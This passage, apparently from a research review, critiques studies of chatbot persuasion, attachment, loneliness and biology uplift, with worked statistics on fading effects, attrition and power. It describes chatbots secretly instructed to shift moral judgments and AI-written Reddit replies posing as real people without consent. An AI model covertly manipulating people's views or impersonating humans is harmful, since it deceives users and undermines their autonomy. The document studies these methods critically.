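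In their earlier political experiments with GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of the effect of the first chat and 42% of the effect of the second remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by about 60% a month, only about 0.01% of it would have been left after 10 months. The 14% that remained in the later experiments suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly, although the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

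#### Moral judgments after two weeks

A small experiment in Hong Kong found no fading. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults to rate the immorality of acts, such as promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. For four of the acts, each participant then talked with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and for four others they had a neutral conversation with a different chatbot. Forty-seven of the participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

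| What the chatbot argued for | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Nothing (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The data suggest that the effect lasted the two weeks, but they don't support Teng and colleagues' description of it as growing stronger. The later ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation for either direction of the effect.

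A bigger difficulty is that the chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Unusually high ratings tend to fall the next time and unusually low ones tend to rise, whatever a chatbot argues, so both changes look like successful persuasion here. The average control rating can't show this drift because it combines high and low first ratings. If one act's rating falls from 8 to 7 and another's rises from 3 to 4, the average stays at 5.5.

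Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. Randomizing the chatbot's direction would have avoided the problem. "Moral values" is also a broad name for what changed. Participants rerated the acts they had discussed, and the chatbot's overall effect on how severely they wanted to punish those acts had disappeared after two weeks.

#### Comparing the follow-ups

The table adds two results from earlier sections, the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues and the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues.

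| What the researchers measured | Delay | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments | 14 to 16 days | All of it |
| Political attitudes, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Intention to vaccinate, after a chatbot | 45 days | None detectable |
| Intention to vaccinate, after a government leaflet | 45 days | 32% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | No significant loss |
| Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |
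| Political attitudes, several AI models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months, while more than half of the change in political attitudes disappeared within one month, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. This may be because someone who learns that a key piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is false has little reason to trust it again, while someone who changes their mind about a tax keeps hearing arguments from both sides. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their models, countries and questions.

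### When participants don't come back

Some participants don't answer follow-up surveys, which can make an effect look more durable than it is. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, an AI's effect is still 10 points for half of them and has vanished for the other half, so the true average is 5 points. If 45 people from the first half answer the follow-up survey but only 25 from the second half do, the average among respondents is 450 / 70 = 6.4 points.

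Researchers can correct for this by reweighting, which means counting each person who returns more heavily if similar people tended to leave:

weight = 1 / chance that such a person returns

In the example, each of the 45 people counts as 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 people and each of the 25 counts as 1 / 0.5 = 2. The weighted average is 5 again. But this works only if the researchers can tell the two kinds of people apart using something they recorded earlier, such as age or the first rating. If people skip the survey because they have gone back to their old view and lost interest, the earlier data won't show it.

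Researchers can use a method called Lee bounds to calculate how wrong the estimate could be. Suppose that 8 of 10 people return in the AI group and 7 of 10 in the control group. One of the 8 would presumably have left if assigned to the control group, but nobody knows which one. If the changes in the AI group are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 points, the average is 6 without the highest and 8 without the lowest. If the control group changed by 2 points on average, the effect lies between 4 and 6 points. The method assumes that the AI treatment made some people more likely to return and nobody less likely.

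Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates after AI and human conversations, and the AI's lead over the humans remained after both corrections. They also calculated the original 12.9-point effect using only the conversations they followed up. Otherwise, a change in who answered could have looked like a fading effect.

Small studies are less able to detect differences between people who drop out and people who stay. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference in age, gender or first ratings between the 6 people who left and the 47 who stayed, but with only 6 people in one group, they could easily have missed a large difference.

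### Can influence build up?

A persuader who knows that effects fade can repeat the conversation. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by 10 points and that 40% of any effect remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the effect right after the latest one approaches

10 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + ...) = 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

and falls to 6.7 points before the next. Repetition would therefore keep the effect alive, but it would not make it grow without limit. The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful if the person has heard the arguments before. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound their effects. The longer trials have mostly looked at skills, attachment and loneliness instead.

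### Spotting fake news with and without help

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether getting an AI's help in spotting fake news makes people better at spotting it themselves. The study had three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four news items alone, two real and two fake, each with a headline and an image. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

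| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI's help, compared with just before it | +21.3 pp on average |
| Alone at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 pp (interval −15.3 to +1.7) |
| Alone after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 pp |

The study's design partly explains why participants did better with the system's help. Beforehand, the researchers removed the 6 of 55 items that the system got wrong, so participants rarely received bad advice.

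The 15.3-point decline is the more worrying result, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison, because the study had no group that did the same tests without AI. If people without AI had also lost 10 points, perhaps because they were bored by the third session, the AI would account for only 5.3 points. Fatigue within each session may also have contributed, since accuracy declined less at the start of sessions than after the AI conversations. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains part of the result. But accuracy fell almost entirely on fake items, and tired people should have done worse on real ones too.

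The study is better evidence that people learned little. At the start of the last session, before receiving any help, participants were no more accurate than they had been a month earlier. Even so, over the month, 18 of the 67 participants had become more confident that the AI was teaching them something. The 67 are a selected group, because 28 of the original 105 participants dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 more for failing attention checks.

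Participants did better alone afterwards if the chatbot had asked them more guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), although they did slightly worse while it was asking. But guiding questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before the conversations (0.46), so people who were already good at the task may simply have been asked more of them. Researchers could test whether the questions help by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers.

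### A month with a warmer chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute studied attachment in its trials of relationship-seeking AI, which Gausen described in her talk. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults for a month of conversations and another 1,506 for a single conversation. Everyone talked with versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

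The researchers varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations, which they scaled by a multiplier from −1 to +1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at +1 it joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own. In the researchers' tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed a strongly steered model but easily changed models that had only written instructions. This stability matters in a month-long trial, where participants have plenty of time to persuade a chatbot to drop its assigned personality.

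The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to personal or political topics, and to a model that did or didn't remember earlier chats. In the longer trial, people talked for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those who began the conversations, 91% finished, and drop-out didn't differ between the groups.

The table compares people who used a warm model (both positive doses) with people who used a cold one (both negative doses), on scales from 0 to 100.

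| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling that the model understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |

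The warm model became less appealing over time, while people grew to like the cold one more. Developers often train models on ratings from single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues point out that such ratings overstate how much people will enjoy a warm model over time. Sadness at the end of each week rose in all groups, and it rose faster with warmer models. Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily task. Losing the task may have added to the sadness in every group.

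Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5, and the full dose put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a dose of +0.28, so a somewhat warmer model might attract people more.

#### Wellbeing and dependence

After the month, the warm and cold groups had the same average emotional health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small effects of warmth. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show how using one for a month differs from not using one.

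People assigned to discuss personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether personal conversations did harm, the researchers compared both groups with people who had talked to the model only once. The personal-topic group was no worse off than the single-conversation group, and the politics group was a little better off. Personal conversations may therefore have done less good than political ones rather than causing harm, but people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty.

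In the single-conversation trial, people who had talked with a warm model were not significantly more interested in AI companionship a month later (+1.3 points, compared with +5.8 after a month of use). Attachment may take repeated conversations, or the effect of the single conversation may have faded, since the researchers surveyed that group weeks after their only conversation but surveyed the month-long group right after their last one. Surveying the month-long group again after a month without the chatbot would help to separate these explanations.

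Kirk and colleagues also counted the people whose ratings showed that they came to want the AI more while liking it less. They regard this pattern as an early sign of dependence, though it isn't a diagnosis of addiction. It applied to 23% of participants. About 25% would have fitted the pattern if wanting and liking had each gone up or down at random, so that number isn't alarming by itself. The difference between the randomized groups is better evidence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The estimate is one more for every 11 people when they discuss personal topics with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one.

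### Loneliness and time spent chatting

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice).

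The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows their estimates after four weeks, adjusted for participants' starting levels.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
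| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All these differences are small. A difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of the standard deviation in participants' loneliness at the start (0.77). Loneliness also fell by 0.02 across the trial, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

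#### Why heavy use isn't a randomized treatment

In the bottom row of the table, people who used ChatGPT longer were lonelier, more dependent and socialized less. This doesn't show that longer use caused these differences, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic, while each participant decided how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. For example, a person whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking with the chatbot for 15 minutes a day. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't account for the breakup, because it happened later. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier survey of people who use companion chatbots, has the same limitation. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they might have been withdrawing from people or filling a gap that already existed.

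Participants chose how long to talk, which also complicates the comparison between voice and text. They talked for 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Fang and colleagues adjusted for this difference, as did a companion paper on the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). This adjustment can make voice and text appear to have different effects when they don't.

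Suppose that chatting has no effect on loneliness, and that half the people in each group score 3 for loneliness and half score 2. In the text group, the lonelier half enjoy the chatbot enough to talk for six minutes, and the others stop after four. In the voice group, everyone talks for six minutes.

| | Average loneliness, everyone | Average loneliness, six-minute users |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.5 | 3.0 |
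| Voice | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Among people who talk for the same time, voice users are half a point less lonely than text users because the text users who talk that long are an unusually lonely group. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for loneliness at the start, which should remove much of this distortion, but not the part that comes from events during the month. Random assignment prevents the distortion only when everyone assigned to voice is compared with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked.

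The same caution applies to the finding that the voice's advantages shrank among heavy users. Participants chose how much to use the system, and the voice may have affected which of them became heavy users.

Drop-out weakens the comparison further. Only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled remained in the final analysis. The researchers excluded people who skipped the task three days in a row, wrote too few messages or didn't keep to their assigned way of talking. Only people in the voice groups could break the last rule, because they could still type, while the text groups couldn't switch to voice. If lonelier people were more reluctant to speak aloud, for instance, excluding those who typed instead would make voice users look less lonely.

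To measure the effect of time spent using an AI system, researchers have to randomize that time. They could assign some people to 5 minutes a day and others to 30, although many people would ignore the instructions. They could instead send reminders to a random half of the participants. If the reminders raise use by 4 minutes a day and loneliness by 0.02 points, the estimated effect is 0.02 / 4 = 0.005 points for each extra daily minute. This estimate applies to people who respond to reminders and assumes that the reminders affect loneliness only by increasing use.

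## Do results hold outside paid studies?

In almost all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with the AI. Outside a study, the effect on a population is roughly the share of people who engage times the average effect on them. If a chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among people who talk with it, but only 2% of the public would choose to, public support rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. In a country with 50 million voters, that is 100,000 people, which is enough to decide a close election but too small a change to notice in a poll.

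The average effect used in this calculation has to be the effect on people who would choose to talk to the chatbot, but a paid study mostly measures other people. If the 2% who would talk are mainly supporters already, the chatbot might move them by only 3 points, and the population effect would be 0.06 points. If they are mainly undecided, the effect could be larger than the study suggests. The calculation also leaves out people who never reply but are annoyed by the invitation.

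### Voter experiments in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how chatbots affect people's views of real candidates before three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the United States, 2,306 citizens rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale about two months before the 2024 election. Each person then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random, and rated the candidates again. The conversation had three rounds and typically lasted six minutes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

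The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table gives the shifts among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, and the share of respondents who changed their stated vote.

| Country | Participants | Shift toward the chatbot's candidate | Changed vote intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 3.9 points toward Harris, about 2 toward Trump | About 1 in 25 |
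| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |

The reported shift toward Trump is 1.51 points in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) and 2.3 in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs. Most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris, which may be why those opinions shifted least.

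David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". About a third of the American effect remained after a month, so a conversation two months before an election would probably have less effect by election day than these figures suggest.

The effect on Trump voters was roughly four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out that this comparison is indirect, because the advertising figures come from earlier experiments with other participants. The ratio also doesn't measure how many voters the chatbots would reach. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) share Simon and Altay's doubts about how such effects would hold up against competing messages.

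### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues' estimate that a chatbot persuades voters more cheaply than advertising does depends heavily on one assumption. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The researchers used the 5-point figure to calculate costs:

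cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / effect on that person

To estimate the cost of advertising, Chen and colleagues assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view. They also asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain if people saw the video as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns usually have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. This reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one voter persuaded per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

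For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk with it.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

These figures assume that the chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in real life while the video loses 99%. If the video instead kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The chatbot would probably lose some of its effect, because Prolific participants seemed, from the transcripts, more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The study therefore doesn't establish which method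 is cheaper.

Chen and colleagues also measured reach, which few studies do. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At 5 points per conversation, the average gain among everyone who saw the offer is 0.04 points. At that rate, they calculate, showing it to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. They think this could be too high, since people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors.

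Conversations with newer models persuade people more. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le compared four newer models with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. If a gain of that size lasted, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, but people would be no more willing to start a conversation.

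Results don't always hold even from one paid study to another. Telling models to give facts made them most persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, but in this study it made no overall difference, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

### AI persuaders in ordinary life

Several American campaigns used AI to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. CBS News reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. A consulting firm, Vector Political, counted over 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts, or about 1.2%. If Parsi's conversations had the 10-point effect in the opening example, his campaign would have gained about 40 supporters.

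A few of these conversations were much longer than those in experiments. Vector says 10% to 20% of people who reply keep going for at least an hour. These people might be affected more than paid participants, or they might just enjoy talking about politics.

These campaigns reported how many conversations they had, but not how many votes they won. To measure the effect on support, a campaign could text a random half of its list and later survey both halves, including people who never replied. If support were 0.17 percentage points higher in the texted half, and 1.7% of that half had replied, the conversations would have raised support among those who replied by 0.17 / 0.017 = 10 points. This assumes the texts had no effect on people who didn't reply.

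Texts from a chatbot may also lower support among people who don't reply. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of campaign outreach. They randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. In both countries, people rated the chatbot as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom of opinion, and thought worse of the organization behind it. If a text lowered support by even 0.1 points among the 98% who don't reply, it would cancel about half of a 0.2-point gain. But participants only imagined the outreach, and a real text may provoke a weaker reaction because people can delete and forget it.

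#### Two experiments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who weren't paid and didn't know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted replies written by language models on *Change My View*, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and give an award to a reply that changes their mind. Their preliminary report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives the share of replies that won an award.

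| Who wrote the reply | Replies that won an award |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details inferred from the poster's history | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on earlier successful replies | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

If the awards were sincere, the AI persuaded some people in an ordinary setting. Its sixfold lead over humans is less certain because the researchers randomized posts among the three AI versions but not between AI and human replies. Their system also drafted 16 replies to each post and chose the best, while the human figure includes direct replies that people may have written quickly. The researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts, which had since been deleted. Even if none of those would have produced an award, the AI's award rate across all 1,061 posts would still be about 7%.

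The randomized part agrees with the paid experiments on the effect of personal details, which made no detectable difference on Reddit and added less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' British study. But people who post in this forum have asked to be challenged, so they may be easier to persuade than most. The results also haven't been peer reviewed. The accounts posed as real people without users' consent, and after protests the university said it would not publish the findings, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

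In a second Reddit experiment, Oda, Makovi and colleagues tested a much simpler kind of influence (*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, 2026). They gave users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to humans or bots, with either praise or a note that the award came from a lottery. They conclude that people may be fairly resistant to such simple manipulation, though not necessarily to a bot that can hold a conversation.

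Neither experiment repeated a measure from a paid study, so we can't calculate how much an effect shrinks outside one.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Some participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. Having the control group chat about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs, doesn't remove this problem, because only the participants who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot can guess which way their rating of Harris is supposed to move.

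If one in five participants adds 10 points to their answer to be helpful, the average rises by 2 points even though nobody has changed their mind. In the voter experiments, a bias of that size could explain half or more of each shift in the United States, but only about a fifth of the shift in Canada.

*Just the facts* provides some evidence against a large bias from participants trying to please the researchers. If that had been their main motive, telling them that the AI would try to change their minds should have increased its effect, but it didn't. The test isn't conclusive, because the warning could also have made people more resistant, which could have cancelled out the increase.

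Another check is to measure actions that take some commitment, since few people would sign a real petition in their own name just to be polite. But signatures collected in a paid study don't show whether people would engage with the AI outside it. Tappin and his co-authors warn that payment gave them a captive audience, and suggest that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle to AI persuasion.

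Researchers can also measure the bias directly by telling a random half of each group that they expect ratings to rise and the other half that they expect ratings to fall. If the two halves answer alike, people probably aren't adjusting their answers to please the researchers. If the halves differ by 4 points, a measured effect of 2 points isn't convincing, because the bias could explain it.

### Programs that answer surveys

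Online participants earn money for each survey they finish, so some may have an AI program complete surveys for them. In a persuasion experiment, one language model would then be trying to persuade another. Random assignment doesn't help, because the programs enter both groups:

measured effect = (1 − *s*) × effect on people + *s* × effect on programs

Suppose a chatbot shifts people's answers by 3 points, but 10% of a study's participants are programs. If the programs' answers shift by 12 points, the researchers will measure 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9 points, which is 30% too high. If the programs' answers don't shift at all, they will measure 2.7 points, which is 10% too low. Either error is possible, because language models playing survey participants don't respond to advice and arguments as people do.

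The usual precautions, such as disabling paste and flagging answers that look machine-written, work best against people who copy answers from a chatbot. A program that can operate a web browser may type its answers and imitate an ordinary person's style. Researchers can't infer how many machine-written answers they missed from the number they caught.

It is safer to confirm that participants are real people before the study begins, for example by inviting registered voters by post. This costs more, and someone who accepts the invitation could still have a program answer the survey. Researchers can also use official turnout records to check whether participants voted, without relying on their answers, but the records don't show whom they voted for.

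### People who start the conversation themselves

Unlike campaigns, everyday assistants already have an audience. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, though nobody had paid him or texted him to do so.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. Even if only 8% of adults use an assistant this way, moving them by 2.5 points would match the total effect of a campaign chatbot that reaches 2% of the public and moves them by 10 points.

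Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports a Yale University study in October 2026 of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. Once users had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The 36% can't be applied to all voters, because many people rarely use chatbots.

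Limited reach is therefore a weaker objection for assistants, but the effect per conversation is harder to estimate. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to support one candidate, while an ordinary assistant usually has no such instruction. In the last days before the midterms, 160 people asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions with the memory feature on and off. In CITP Blog's preliminary analysis, answers with memory on leaned slightly more toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting advice contained an outright recommendation, perhaps because these users asked set questions, whereas those in the Yale study first explained their views. The audit did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

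If an assistant pushes Democrats and Republicans equally far toward their own parties, its average effect on the vote will be close to zero even though the two groups have moved apart. A study of everyday use would need to report the effect on each party's supporters separately.

Chen, Kalla and Le warn that a company, or someone who had gained control of its system, could instruct a popular assistant to favor one side. The persuasion experiments would then be more directly relevant. No one would have to pay to recruit users, and many would already trust the assistant. Researchers can't ethically test this on an unsuspecting public before an election. But they could recruit people who already use an assistant, switch its memory on for a random half with their consent, and ask everyone after the election how they voted. They would still pay people to answer surveys, but not to talk with the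 AI.

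## How many participants are needed to detect small or uneven effects?

Many of the effects in dispute are small. In the American voter experiments, a chatbot that argued for Trump produced a shift of about 2 points out of 100 among people who had opposed him. A shift that small is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between people's answers. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, accepting a one-in-five chance of missing such an effect.

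### The basic calculation

Suppose researchers assign *n* people to each of two groups and compare the average ratings. The answer would differ a little each time they ran the experiment, because chance decides who lands in which group. The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference:

standard error = √(2 × variance / n)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. By convention, researchers call a result significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would still miss it, since half of their estimates would fall below the true value. For 80% of studies to find it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors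 and solving for *n* gives:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / effect² ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The table uses a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| True effect | People per group | People per group, with a first rating |
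|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 35 |
| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,530 |

The last column assumes that researchers also asked for a rating before the conversation and that it correlates 0.8 with the final one. The first rating then predicts much of the variation between people, leaving 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 unexplained, so the study needs only 36% as many people. This reduction is available for attitude questions but rarely for real acts, because researchers have no earlier measurement of whether people will sign a petition they haven't yet seen.

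Measuring each participant both with and without AI can reduce the number of participants needed even further, but it may bias the result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group wrote plans without the model and revised them with it on a second day. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement combines the model's effect with the effect of a second day's work.

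Some researchers recruit as many people as they can. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their experiments on expert persuaders, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each kind of human persuader. Their estimates of the AI's lead over the humans had margins of error of about 1.5 points, so they had an 80% chance of detecting a lead of roughly 2 points.

### Rare harms

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the calculation becomes:

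n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people would have a mental health crisis without a chatbot and 2 in 1,000 would have one with it. Researchers would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling of risk, and they would expect only about 24 crises in the group without the chatbot and 47 in the group with it. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, a single 15-minute session with 47,000 people would cost £141,000, and a harm like this might take months to appear.

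A study that finds no cases can also be misleading. If the true rate were 0.3%, a study of 1,000 people would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding none, so it can't rule out a rate of up to 0.3%. Statisticians use 3/*n* as a shortcut for this upper limit, where *n* is the number of participants. For a product with 100 million users, 0.3% is 300,000 people.

Researchers can instead measure a milder, more common outcome, such as a rise in distress scores. That takes far fewer participants, but it helps only if the milder outcome goes along with the severe one. A chatbot could slightly improve the mood of most users and still push a few into crisis.

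### Nine successes among 153 people

Low success rates cause the same difficulty in studies of uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. The main outcome was whether a participant finished a particular three of the five tasks.

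The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish all three. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Only 5 of 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2%) actually finished. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

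The researchers then reanalyzed the same data, combining all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at 85.5%. The earlier interval also ends at 2.62, but this new estimate is a prediction for a task that nobody in the trial attempted. For the original set of three tasks, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

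The researchers chose this analysis because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It is still useful because participants who failed differed in how far they got, which a count of nine successes doesn't show. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than the comparison group had completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

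### What "no significant difference" means

The trial's main result gives no evidence that the models helped novices finish the three tasks, and it makes an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for those models and people like these participants. The models may still have helped, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

According to the abstract, the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as substantial, because the data are consistent with a doubling of the success rate. The claim also covers only models from mid-2025.

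A study can provide good evidence that an effect is close to zero only if it is as precise as Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial was about chatbot warmth and emotional health. Researchers can show this formally with an equivalence test, in which they state beforehand the smallest effect that would matter and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside that limit. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a confidence interval of plus or minus 1 point requires about 4,800 people per group.

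In a safety study, the most harmful effect within the confidence interval is usually more informative than whether the result is statistically significant. For example, Kowal and colleagues object that Google's study of Gemini 3 Pro was too small. To judge that objection, a reader needs to know the largest increase in manipulation that the study's data can't rule out.

### When an average hides a harmed minority

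Even a precise average can poorly describe how people were affected. Suppose a companion chatbot raises wellbeing by 3 points for 90% of users and lowers it by 17 points for the other 10%. The average effect is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = +1 point, so a very large trial would show a slight benefit.

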